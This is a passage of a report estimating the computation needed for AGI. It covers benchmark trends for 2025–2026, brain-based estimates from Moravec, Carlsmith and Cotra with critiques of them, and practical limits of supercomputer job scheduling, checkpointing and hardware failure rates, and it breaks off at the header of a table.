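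This report counts a machine as AGI if it can do the work, even clumsily. But a system that needs separate practice for every kind of task will need far more computation and data than one that can apply a few ideas across fields, and it may fail at tasks nobody thought to train it on.

### Can anyone predict the jumps?

Below a threshold like the one at 2.2, all scores are at chance and show no trend to extend, so researchers have looked for something else to measure. In 2023, Shengding Hu and colleagues proposed having a small model try each problem repeatedly until it succeeds. Even if it succeeds only once in 100,000 tries, researchers can compare its success rate with a slightly larger model's, whereas an ordinary test would score both at zero. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu's team used this method to forecast how well it would write programs.

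*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) studies reasoning, which usually appears only in models of several billion parameters, using models of a billion parameters or fewer. It measures how much probability these small models give to the steps of a solution written by a much stronger model, rather than whether their final answers are right. This measure correlates with the scores of models of up to 32 billion parameters.

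Such methods make the jumps on known tests much less mysterious. But they require someone to choose the test beforehand, and the second also needs a stronger model to write the solutions. No such model exists for abilities beyond those of the best existing system. The methods are therefore more useful to a company planning its next model than to someone asking how much computation AGI would take.

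### The record of 2025 and 2026

By one measure, recent progress has been very steady. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many AI tests into its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the institute found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, much faster than before. Its later figures, for September 2024 to September 2026, show a rise of 14 points a year. The top score was 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026.

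Scores on individual tests look very different. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%, when the test appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

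The two records are compatible because a test measures only the range of ability that its questions cover. The scores of a steadily improving series of models therefore stay near zero, climb quickly through the middle and level off near the top. One way to allow for this is to look at the odds, the share of the available score that a model earns divided by the share it misses. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds were about 1 to 199 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They multiplied by 86 in four months and by a further 3.9 in six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a law, but they show no sign of a sudden break between March and September.

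Progress in mathematics has followed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high-school problems still challenged AI systems in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, the systems were solving problems meant for top human experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported in January 2026 that the record on the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath test had risen from 19% to 31%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier but 3% on another Epoch test, made up of unsolved problems. Depending on the test, progress therefore seems either about to end for lack of questions or hardly begun.

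### Why the calendar is a poor measure of computation

None of this shows how ability responds to computation alone, because between March and September 2026 companies could change the design of their models, the training data, the practice that models get after learning to predict text, and the amount of computation they spend on each answer. The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% on the same puzzles with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the one to compare with those of earlier models.

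Better training can outweigh a great deal of computation. Du and colleagues mention LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta that beat GPT-3 on exam questions with less training computation and about a thirteenth of the parameters. It was trained on more text, which Meta had filtered better. A graph of the best score each year would show this improvement only as a change over time, and a careless reader would attribute it to bigger machines.

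If the largest training runs grow several-fold each year, a steady gain of 14 points a year means that each further 14 points takes several times as much computation as the last. Better methods and data account for some of those points, so computation alone would have raised the score by less.

Apparent leaps can also come from a search that nobody had tried before. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that to show a new ability, OpenAI would have to show that earlier models lacked it. A skilled mathematician had already got a released model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to reproduce the result. The comparison is imperfect, because a disproof is easier to find once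 you know that the conjecture is false, but it suggests that the ability may have existed for a while before anyone used it.

Researchers have to hold everything else fixed to isolate the effect of computation, as Du and colleagues did. Their largest run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is slightly more than GPT-3 and about forty times less than GPT-4, so the cleanest evidence on thresholds comes from models much smaller than those people now debate.

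### What more running time buys a trained model

Computation can also go into inference. In his 1993 essay, Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, however quickly they passed, would add up to any human insight, though he thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

Early language models benefited from more time only if they were already capable enough to use it. One way to give a model more time is to have it write out its reasoning before it answers. Wei and colleagues reported that this helped only models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more, while smaller ones did as well or better by answering straight away. Similarly, models that learned to write down the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions gained from doing so only above about 40 million parameters.

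OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length, and plotted its accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition against the computation used per answer. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the computation was multiplied by a given factor. With one attempt per problem, o1 got 74% right. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, which used 64 times the computation, raised the score by nine percentage points to 83%. Using a scoring program to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

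In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model attempt the same problems many times. On a set of software faults from SWE-bench, it fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each and 56% at least once with 250 attempts. Repeated attempts work well for software because a program can test each repair and reject the bad ones. For problems without an automatic check, the usual methods of picking the best answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, and often failed to identify a correct answer the model had already produced.

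### The Erdős test

Mathematical proofs are useful for testing the limits of extra running time, since a computer can check them if somebody writes them in a suitable language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 conjectures associated with Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he found most interesting and difficult. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Each attempt ends after $300 of computation or 72 hours of work.

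Four of the five models tested solved nothing. The fifth, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved two conjectures, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. For comparison, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January that AI attempts on Erdős problems in general succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, mostly on the easier ones.

Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give the results of all attempts, including those under the cap:

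| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | | |

Problem number 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. In the set 1, 2, 4, 8, no two different selections of numbers have the same total, and each new number is double the previous largest. Erdős believed that the largest number in any set with this property could be smaller than doubling gives by at most a fixed factor. Astra proved that for any factor, some set does better.

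Astra solved two conjectures under the cap and five across all attempts. Epoch estimates that the capped run cost roughly $20,000 and that all attempts together cost over $220,000. That is about $10,000 per solution under the cap and $44,000 overall. The comparison is loose because Epoch spent some of the extra money on solving the same conjectures again, and changed the set-up as well as the budget.

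An accounting error provides a better comparison. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used the rates of an older model, which were about half as high. The failed attempts in the capped run had really cost between $545 and $572. Astra also disproved number 1 in that run, for $405, but Epoch removed this result from the score once it knew the true price. Nearly doubling the budget had therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three. The comparison may not be quite fair, because Astra could see the understated costs and paced its work by them.

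Astra spent about $15 an hour, so $300 lasted around 20 hours, well short of the 72-hour limit. Some of that money went on writing proofs in Lean rather than on finding them. When people translated the 18-page disproof of the equal-distance conjecture into Lean, it came to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model might therefore find a proof and run out of money while writing it up. OpenAI's own figures leave out that stage. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that finding solutions to ten open problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens at the older model's prices. Nobody can calculate a success rate from that without knowing how many other problems OpenAI tried.

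### Where extra time stops helping

In the table, Astra solved two conjectures every time, three some of the time, and 56 never. More attempts help most with the three it solved some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is one in three, three attempts give a 70% chance. If *q* is 1%, an even chance takes 69 attempts, which would cost about $21,000 at $300 each. If *q* is one in a million, it takes about 693,000 attempts and $208 million.

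For the 56 conjectures, 172 failures in a row suggest that *q* averages less than about 2%. If it were 2%, that many failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. The results can't distinguish a conjecture that needs a hundred more attempts from one that Astra couldn't solve in a thousand years, just as Vinge's dog couldn't reach human insight in that time. Longer attempts may also solve conjectures that repeated short ones can't, and Epoch hasn't yet systematically measured how the number of solutions grows with the budget for each attempt.

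Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. That is twelve more than Astra had solved for Epoch. Epoch had made repeated attempts on all but seven of the conjectures Astra left unsolved, so Astra had already failed at least twice on at least five of the twelve. OpenAI's proofs came from an unreleased model, so a better model, a larger budget or both could explain the additional solutions.

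## How much computation intelligence takes

Test scores show how fast AI systems are improving but not how much further they have to go. To estimate how much computing AGI would need, researchers have studied the human brain, the one general intelligence known to exist. They have estimated how fast it computes, how much computing it does while a person grows up, and how much all the brains in our evolutionary history did together. An exascale machine could match the total for one upbringing in about 12 days, but it would need more than 200,000 times the age of the universe to match the total for evolution.

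### How fast the brain computes

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, began with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or motion in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
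3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10^9 instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so a computer would need about 10^14 instructions a second to match it.

An instruction isn't quite a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled up by number of neurons instead of size and got 10^13, a tenfold difference. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain works much as the retina does.

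Moravec used the lower figure to predict that a $10,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he again expected cheap machines to have enough power in the 2020s. He was right about the hardware, at least by his own measure, since a $10,000 chip could do about 10^14 FLOP/s in 2020.

That figure comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to counting signals between neurons, a method Byrnes later adapted. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 2 signals a second at each, and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives a total of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He trusted estimates like Moravec's less, because the retina may be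 unlike the rest of the brain.

Carlsmith also looked for an upper limit, using the brain's energy supply. The brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules (Landauer's limit), so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, a computer shouldn't need more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to match the brain. Carlsmith found this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

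Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He warned that he isn't a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a machine sustaining 10^18 FLOP/s could do one second of human thinking in a thousandth of a second, or run a thousand such minds at human speed. If it takes 10^21 FLOP/s, the same machine would need about 17 minutes to do one second of thinking. Both figures assume a program that does what the brain does without copying its biology in detail, because copying the biology would be far slower.

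These figures also cover only inference. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that classifies pictures. It uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture, but its training took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

### One lifetime of learning

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She thought a single model with that much effect would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, though transformative AI isn't the same as AGI. She called her reference points in nature "biological anchors".

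One anchor is the computing that a brain does between birth and a person's most productive years. She took this to be about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

At 10^18 FLOP/s, that takes 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days. The result moves in step with the estimate of the brain's speed:

| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | 32 years of learning, FLOP | Time at 10^18 FLOP/s |
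| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 3 hours |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 12 days |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 3 years |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 32,000 years |

Cotra didn't believe that 10^24 FLOP would be enough. AI systems need far more practice than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, on 400,000 years' worth of play, whereas professional players typically train for a few years. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. According to a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, when engineers imitate something in nature, their version tends to cost between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much to make as the natural one.

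She multiplied the figure by 1,000, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She then argued that if AGI were so cheap, some company would already have built it. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and several companies could have spent far more. To allow for this, she raised her median to 10^28 FLOP, which would take the exascale machine about 320 years. She gave the lifetime hypothesis itself a 5% chance.

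Byrnes thinks it deserves much more. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he objects that her reasons come from existing neural networks and wouldn't apply to a program that learns the way the brain does. The argument about companies also doesn't rule out a method that needs little computation but that nobody had found by 2020.

### Learning at a neural network's pace

Cotra gave 65% of her weight to a calculation that combines the brain's speed with the amount of practice neural networks need:

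training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in one second. *P* is its number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of examples it must learn from. She estimated *K* at about 1,700 and *α* at about 0.8 from theory and the record of existing networks. *H*, the horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

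She tried the formula on a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed that it would need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's (*F* = 10^11, *P* = 3 × 10^9) and that each lesson would last an hour (*H* = 3,600 seconds). The model would need about 65 billion lessons and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training would take about eight months at 10^18 FLOP/s and cost $200 million at her optimistic 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. She wasn't surprised that nobody had spent this much on a machine that learned video games.

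For a transformative model, she assumed 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, and about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She was most uncertain about *H*. When a model is trained to predict text, each prediction can be checked almost at once against the actual next word. But if the model is being trained to learn well, it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better. Evolution involved delays of that length, since an animal's success depended on its whole life.

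Cotra considered horizons (*H*) from one second to 32 years. The formula multiplies by *H*, so the choice of horizon can change the answer a billionfold. She therefore made separate estimates for horizons of seconds to minutes, minutes to days, and hours to decades. Developers may be able to keep the horizon short by having a model imitate experts, by rewarding steps that people recognise as sensible, or by training it on short pieces of reasoning that it can chain together.

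She also tried a much smaller *P*, the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome, because evolution searched through genomes rather than through every possible setting of a brain's synapses. With horizons of a year or more, this gives 3 × 10^33 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than her long-horizon estimate. But researchers would have to invent a way to turn a short description into a working brain, as genes do. If that were easy, her video-game learner would have cost only a few million dollars.

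### Repeating evolution

Cotra's largest estimate covers all the computing that animal brains have done since the first neurons. She put their origin about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. The average ancestor was probably tiny, so she used nematodes, small worms of which about 10^21 are alive at any time. If each does 10,000 FLOP/s, together they do 10^25:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

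At 10^18 FLOP/s, this would take about 3 × 10^15 years. The number of nematodes alone could be ten times lower or higher, which would change the time to 3 × 10^14 or 3 × 10^16 years.

Georgia Ray's essay *How many neurons are there?* offers a partial check, estimating that evolution involved between 10^32 and 10^33 neuron-years. If every neuron did as much computing as Cotra assumes for a nematode's, the total is between 10^41 and 10^42 FLOP. If each did as much as a human neuron, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole human brain, the total is as much as 4 × 10^44 FLOP.

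Engineers could probably avoid much of the computation that evolution used. Cotra points out that the number of animals depended on how many the environment could feed, not on how many an efficient search would need. Luck also often determined which animals survived, so survival was a poor measure of ability. She compares evolution with AlphaStar, whose entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution. If intelligence required as much computation as evolution used, AlphaStar should have been no more intelligent than a primitive jellyfish.

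Other considerations raise the figure. It includes the computation done by brains but not by the world they lived in, and a re-run would have to simulate enough of that world for evolution to favor intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), add that anyone who asks this question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. If it evolves on only one in a million planets with animals, an average search would need a million times more computation than Earth's did. They thought other evidence, such as similar abilities evolving separately in different animals, could at least partly resolve this worry.

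Cotra's medians, all for the methods of 2020 plus a few years of work on them, were:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP to train | Time at 10^18 FLOP/s | Her weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 320 years | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 320,000 years | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 95 million years | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 950 million years | 30% |
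| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 3 × 10^12 years | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 3 × 10^15 years | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that even evolution's total would be too little.

### What real training runs have used

Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine sustaining 10^18 FLOP/s would have needed 16 years. Finishing in 100 days would take 58 such machines, or the equivalent in AI chips. These chips get much of their speed from using lower-precision numbers than Linpack allows. An exascale supercomputer is therefore no longer a good measure of the largest practical run.

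Newer models have probably taken more computation to train. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing the computation used in the largest runs growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a run finished in the autumn of 2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, though this is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model.

GPT-3 took about a third of the computation in Cotra's unadjusted lifetime. Google's PaLM exceeded a full lifetime in 2022, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to Epoch AI's guide to her report. Grok 4 took about 500 lifetimes' worth, yet few people would say it could do the whole range of human intellectual work. The more likely explanation is that existing methods learn much less from each operation than a child does. The brain may instead compute faster than Carlsmith thought, but a lifetime would match Grok 4's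 training run only if the brain did 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above the range he found most plausible.

This comparison counts against the simplest version of the idea that computing power is enough, because a human lifetime's worth of arithmetic has not given machines a human range of abilities. It also weakens the claim that machines can't do as much computing as people. But it can't show how much of the child's advantage comes from a better learning algorithm, which researchers might discover, and how much had to come from evolution beforehand.

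Grok 4's run still used 2 × 10^14 times less computation than Cotra's evolution estimate. At her 2020 price, repeating evolution would cost $10^24, or about ten billion years of the world's economic output. If AGI required that much computation, nobody could supply it. But we don't know how much of evolution's work was necessary, so falling short of this total doesn't show that AGI is out of reach.

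Most of Cotra's estimates lie between these extremes, and how Grok 4's run compares with them depends on how much algorithms have improved since 2020. By the figures in Alexander's review, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. That is a factor of 243 over five years, which would make Grok 4's run equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. This is twelve times Cotra's adjusted lifetime median and about one-eightieth of her short-horizon median. If algorithms have improved only tenfold, which is roughly what Byrnes estimates for the period since 2018, the run is equivalent to 5 × 10^27 FLOP and falls below even the adjusted lifetime median.

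### Do brains tell us anything about machines?

Yudkowsky rejected this way of reasoning in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations. It opens with Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that brains and machines use resources so differently that we can't infer much about what one needs from what the other needs. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive as soon as people could supply a computer with 20 watts.

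He also expected researchers to find new kinds of methods that would make the old calculations irrelevant. Cotra allowed for steady gains in algorithmic efficiency, but he had in mind changes too large to treat as a yearly percentage improvement. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build at any price in 1900 but which were common by 1920.

Cotra's defenders answer that her figures were not meant to identify the most efficient way to build AGI. According to Epoch AI's guide, one can read her forecast as a "soft upper bound". Training a single enormous model is a crude approach, so if it would work by a certain date, a cleverer method may well work sooner. Carlsmith had similarly noted that his methods can suggest that a given computing speed is enough, but not that a lower speed would fail. Yudkowsky replied that such estimates are of very little use for predicting when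 AGI will arrive. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

Yudkowsky was right that no biological quantity sets a minimum. The brain's speed is good evidence that running a general intelligence needn't take an astronomical amount of computation. For training, Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky reluctantly suggested an anchor somewhere between the computation of a human childhood and that of evolution. That range spans about seventeen orders of magnitude and includes every estimate in Cotra's table.

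### How the forecast turned out

Cotra combined her estimates with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms. She arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040.

Looking back in 2026, Alexander thought the method had held up well but its headline date was probably about twenty years too late. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, and she more or less predicted the rush to build data centres. Her large mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI later put the figure at 200%.

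She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that between 2012 and 2019, researchers had reduced the computation needed to match the network AlexNet by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. She also said she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while many remained for the most advanced models.

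Earlier forecasts put growth in the useful computation of the biggest runs at 3.6-fold a year, counting both extra hardware and better algorithms, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up its own development, the expected date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

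Alexander thought the kind of change Yudkowsky expected had not yet occurred. The main surprise since 2020 was the jump around 2024, when developers began giving models more computation to work out each answer, but he considered it too small to count. He did say Yudkowsky had been right that the predicted dates were too late. Yudkowsky had argued that either existing methods would produce results quickly or researchers would find new ones, and the first seemed to be happening.

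Alexander is less convincing on horizon length. He considers Cotra's shortest horizon ruled out, citing the research group METR's measurements of how long people need for the tasks that AI systems can complete. Systems had long since passed tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 were approaching tasks that take a full day. But Cotra's horizon is the delay before a learner gets useful feedback in training, not the length of the jobs it can do afterwards. Language models get most of their training feedback almost immediately, so if they can do jobs that take people hours, short horizons may be enough for more than she expected.

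The track record also tests only the part of the forecast about how quickly the supply of useful computation would grow. Nobody can check how much computation AGI needs until somebody builds it. Alexander grants that Cotra's average of the anchors might look reasonable by luck.

The writer Nostalgebraist had complained that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that hardware would keep improving, since with enough growth any requirement can eventually be met. Alexander answered that every forecast has background assumptions and that AGI seems likely to arrive before this one fails. But how much the requirement matters depends heavily on that growth. If useful computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year and the requirement is 1,000 times higher than estimated, AGI arrives about three years later than forecast. If the largest runs stop growing and only algorithms improve, at threefold a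 year, the delay is a little over six years. If algorithms stall as well, developers can make up the difference only by running the same machines a thousand times longer.

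## How long a single computation can be kept running

The largest language-model training runs last weeks or months, according to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on networking software for AI clusters. A 100-day run made a thousand times longer on the same machines would take about 270 years. Jobs on public supercomputers usually have to stop within a day or two, but that limit is only a rule for sharing the machine, and a well-written program can get round it. Breakdowns and ageing hardware are bigger obstacles to long runs.

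### Sharing a supercomputer

A large supercomputer consists of thousands of nodes, each a computer in its own right. The centre that runs it gives each research project an allocation, which is a budget of node-hours (a node-hour is one node for one hour). To use this allocation, a project member submits a batch job, stating how many nodes it needs and for how long, and scheduling software determines when the job starts.

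Frontier, an exascale machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ranks waiting jobs mainly by how long they have waited. The laboratory's computing centre, OLCF, has a mandate to devote a large part of the machine to very big jobs, so a job that uses at least 5,645 nodes joins the queue as if it had already waited eight days, according to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*. While the scheduler gathers nodes for such a job, it can use them for small jobs that will finish before the big job starts, but only because every job has a time limit.

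NERSC, the centre in California that runs the Perlmutter supercomputer, warns users in *QOSes and Charges* that a job may wait in the queue much longer than its maximum running time. Users can move nearer the front by accepting a charge of two or four times the normal number of node-hours.

Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and LUMI, in Finland, have similar arrangements. The table combines the limits for Frontier and Perlmutter with those in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Running Jobs on Aurora* and LUMI's *Slurm partitions*.

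| Machine | Limit for large jobs | Longest limit for small jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | 12 hours on 184 to 9,472 nodes | 24 hours on up to 64 nodes |
| Aurora | 24 hours on 2,000 to 10,624 nodes | 7 days on up to 16 nodes |
| Perlmutter | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| LUMI, GPU nodes | 2 days on up to 1,024 nodes | 3 days on up to 4 nodes |

These limits have hardly changed in almost twenty years. In 2008, the *Scheduling Policy* for Jaguar, an earlier machine at Oak Ridge, allowed 24 hours for the largest jobs and 12 hours or less for the rest. Frontier is more than a thousand times faster than Jaguar was then, so a single job can now do much more computation.

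Centres need the limits because they don't normally interrupt a job to make room for another. *Responsible use*, a page of advice for LUMI users, gives the example of a user who requests 512 nodes, half of one section of the machine, while every other job there runs for the full two days. If those jobs end at evenly spaced times, the scheduler takes about a day to collect 512 free nodes. With a two-month limit, it would take about a month.

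A centre can make exceptions to its time limits. OLCF invites users who need longer runs to ask, and it can reserve nodes for one project, though the reserved time counts against that project's allocation even if the nodes go unused. But even a job with no time limit would have to stop when engineers service the machine. At Argonne, this happens on some Mondays, according to ALCF's *queue scheduling* page.

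### Carrying on in the next job

The time limit applies to each job, and one computation can consist of many jobs. Before its time runs out, a program can save a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to continue. The next job loads the checkpoint and carries on. Frontier's scheduler can send a program a signal a few minutes before the end, and users can submit the next job in advance, set to start only after the first has finished.

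A machine doing 10^18 FLOP/s needs about 12 days to do 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's unadjusted figure for one lifetime of learning. Aurora's 24-hour limit would split that computation into 12 chained jobs, and Frontier's 12-hour limit would split it into 24. The user also has to wait for each job to start. If each of the 12 jobs waited a week, the whole computation would take about three months.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its Salamandra language models on a cluster that it later opened to other users. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 days of effective training for the model with 2 billion parameters and 49 days for the one with 7 billion. A third model, with 40 billion, was still in training, and the team expected it to take about 215 days. Whenever an error stopped the training, somebody had to submit a new job, and once other users had access, each new job had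 to wait until enough nodes were free. A shared machine can therefore run a computation for seven weeks, and probably for seven months, if people keep restarting it and can wait for nodes.

The allocation is harder to get around than the time limit. Running 9,472 of Frontier's nodes for twelve days would use 2.7 million node-hours. The sample project in OLCF's guide has an allocation of 20,000 node-hours, enough to run the same nodes for about two hours. A project that has used up its allocation can still submit jobs, but the scheduler treats them as if they had joined the queue 30 days later, or a year later once the project has used more than 125% of its allocation. A company that owns its cluster has no such queue and can run one computation on all of it for as long as it likes.

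### Programs that are expensive to save

Saving takes little time if a program has little data to save relative to the machine's write speed. JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, has about 6,000 nodes with four chips each. *Jupiter State Of Matters* (von St. Vieth, 2025) reports that each chip has 216 gigabytes of memory and that the storage system can write 1.1 terabytes a second. A simulation that filled all this memory would have about 5,200 terabytes to save. Saving would take nearly 80 minutes and loading about an hour. Together they would take up a tenth of every job under a 24-hour limit and a fifth under a 12-hour limit.

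Training a language model is much easier to interrupt, because the program can recompute most of what the chips hold in memory. It has to save the parameters and a few running averages for each one, typically about 14 bytes per parameter. For a model with 102 billion parameters, that comes to 1.4 terabytes, which JUPITER could write in under two seconds at full speed.

In practice, storage systems are slower than their ratings. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a Korean model of this size on 504 graphics processors. While saving, the program wrote about 40 gigabytes a second on average, which was 16% of the storage system's maximum. At that speed, saving 1.4 terabytes takes 36 seconds. The engineers also found a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 nodes but not in tests with two to four, so a small trial may not show how long saving will take.

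Checkpointing also depends on the programmer. The warning signal on Frontier achieves nothing unless somebody has written code that responds to it by saving.

Programs that interact with the outside world are harder to restart from a checkpoint. Suppose an AI system negotiates with customers all day, breaks down, and restarts from last night's checkpoint. It has lost the day's conversations, which the customers still remember. Its developers would have to record everything that happened after the checkpoint and feed it back in. This is usually possible, but it takes more planning than restarting a simulation whose environment is saved in the checkpoint too.

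### How often large machines break down

Most large training runs synchronize all their chips, so a single fault can stop thousands of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Meta had planned 47 of them, such as for software updates. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

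Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and people had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days.

Larger machines break down more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* gives the example of a network link that works for five years on average before it fails. A cluster with 100,000 such links would have a failure about every 26 minutes. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, cites measurements that support this inverse relationship between a machine's size and the time between failures for jobs on more than 32 chips.

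Machines of different sizes can be compared by multiplying each one's average time between interruptions by its number of chips. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 chips. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives two more figures from Meta. The table converts that paper's server counts to chips by assuming eight chips per server.

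| Machine or job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-years per interruption |
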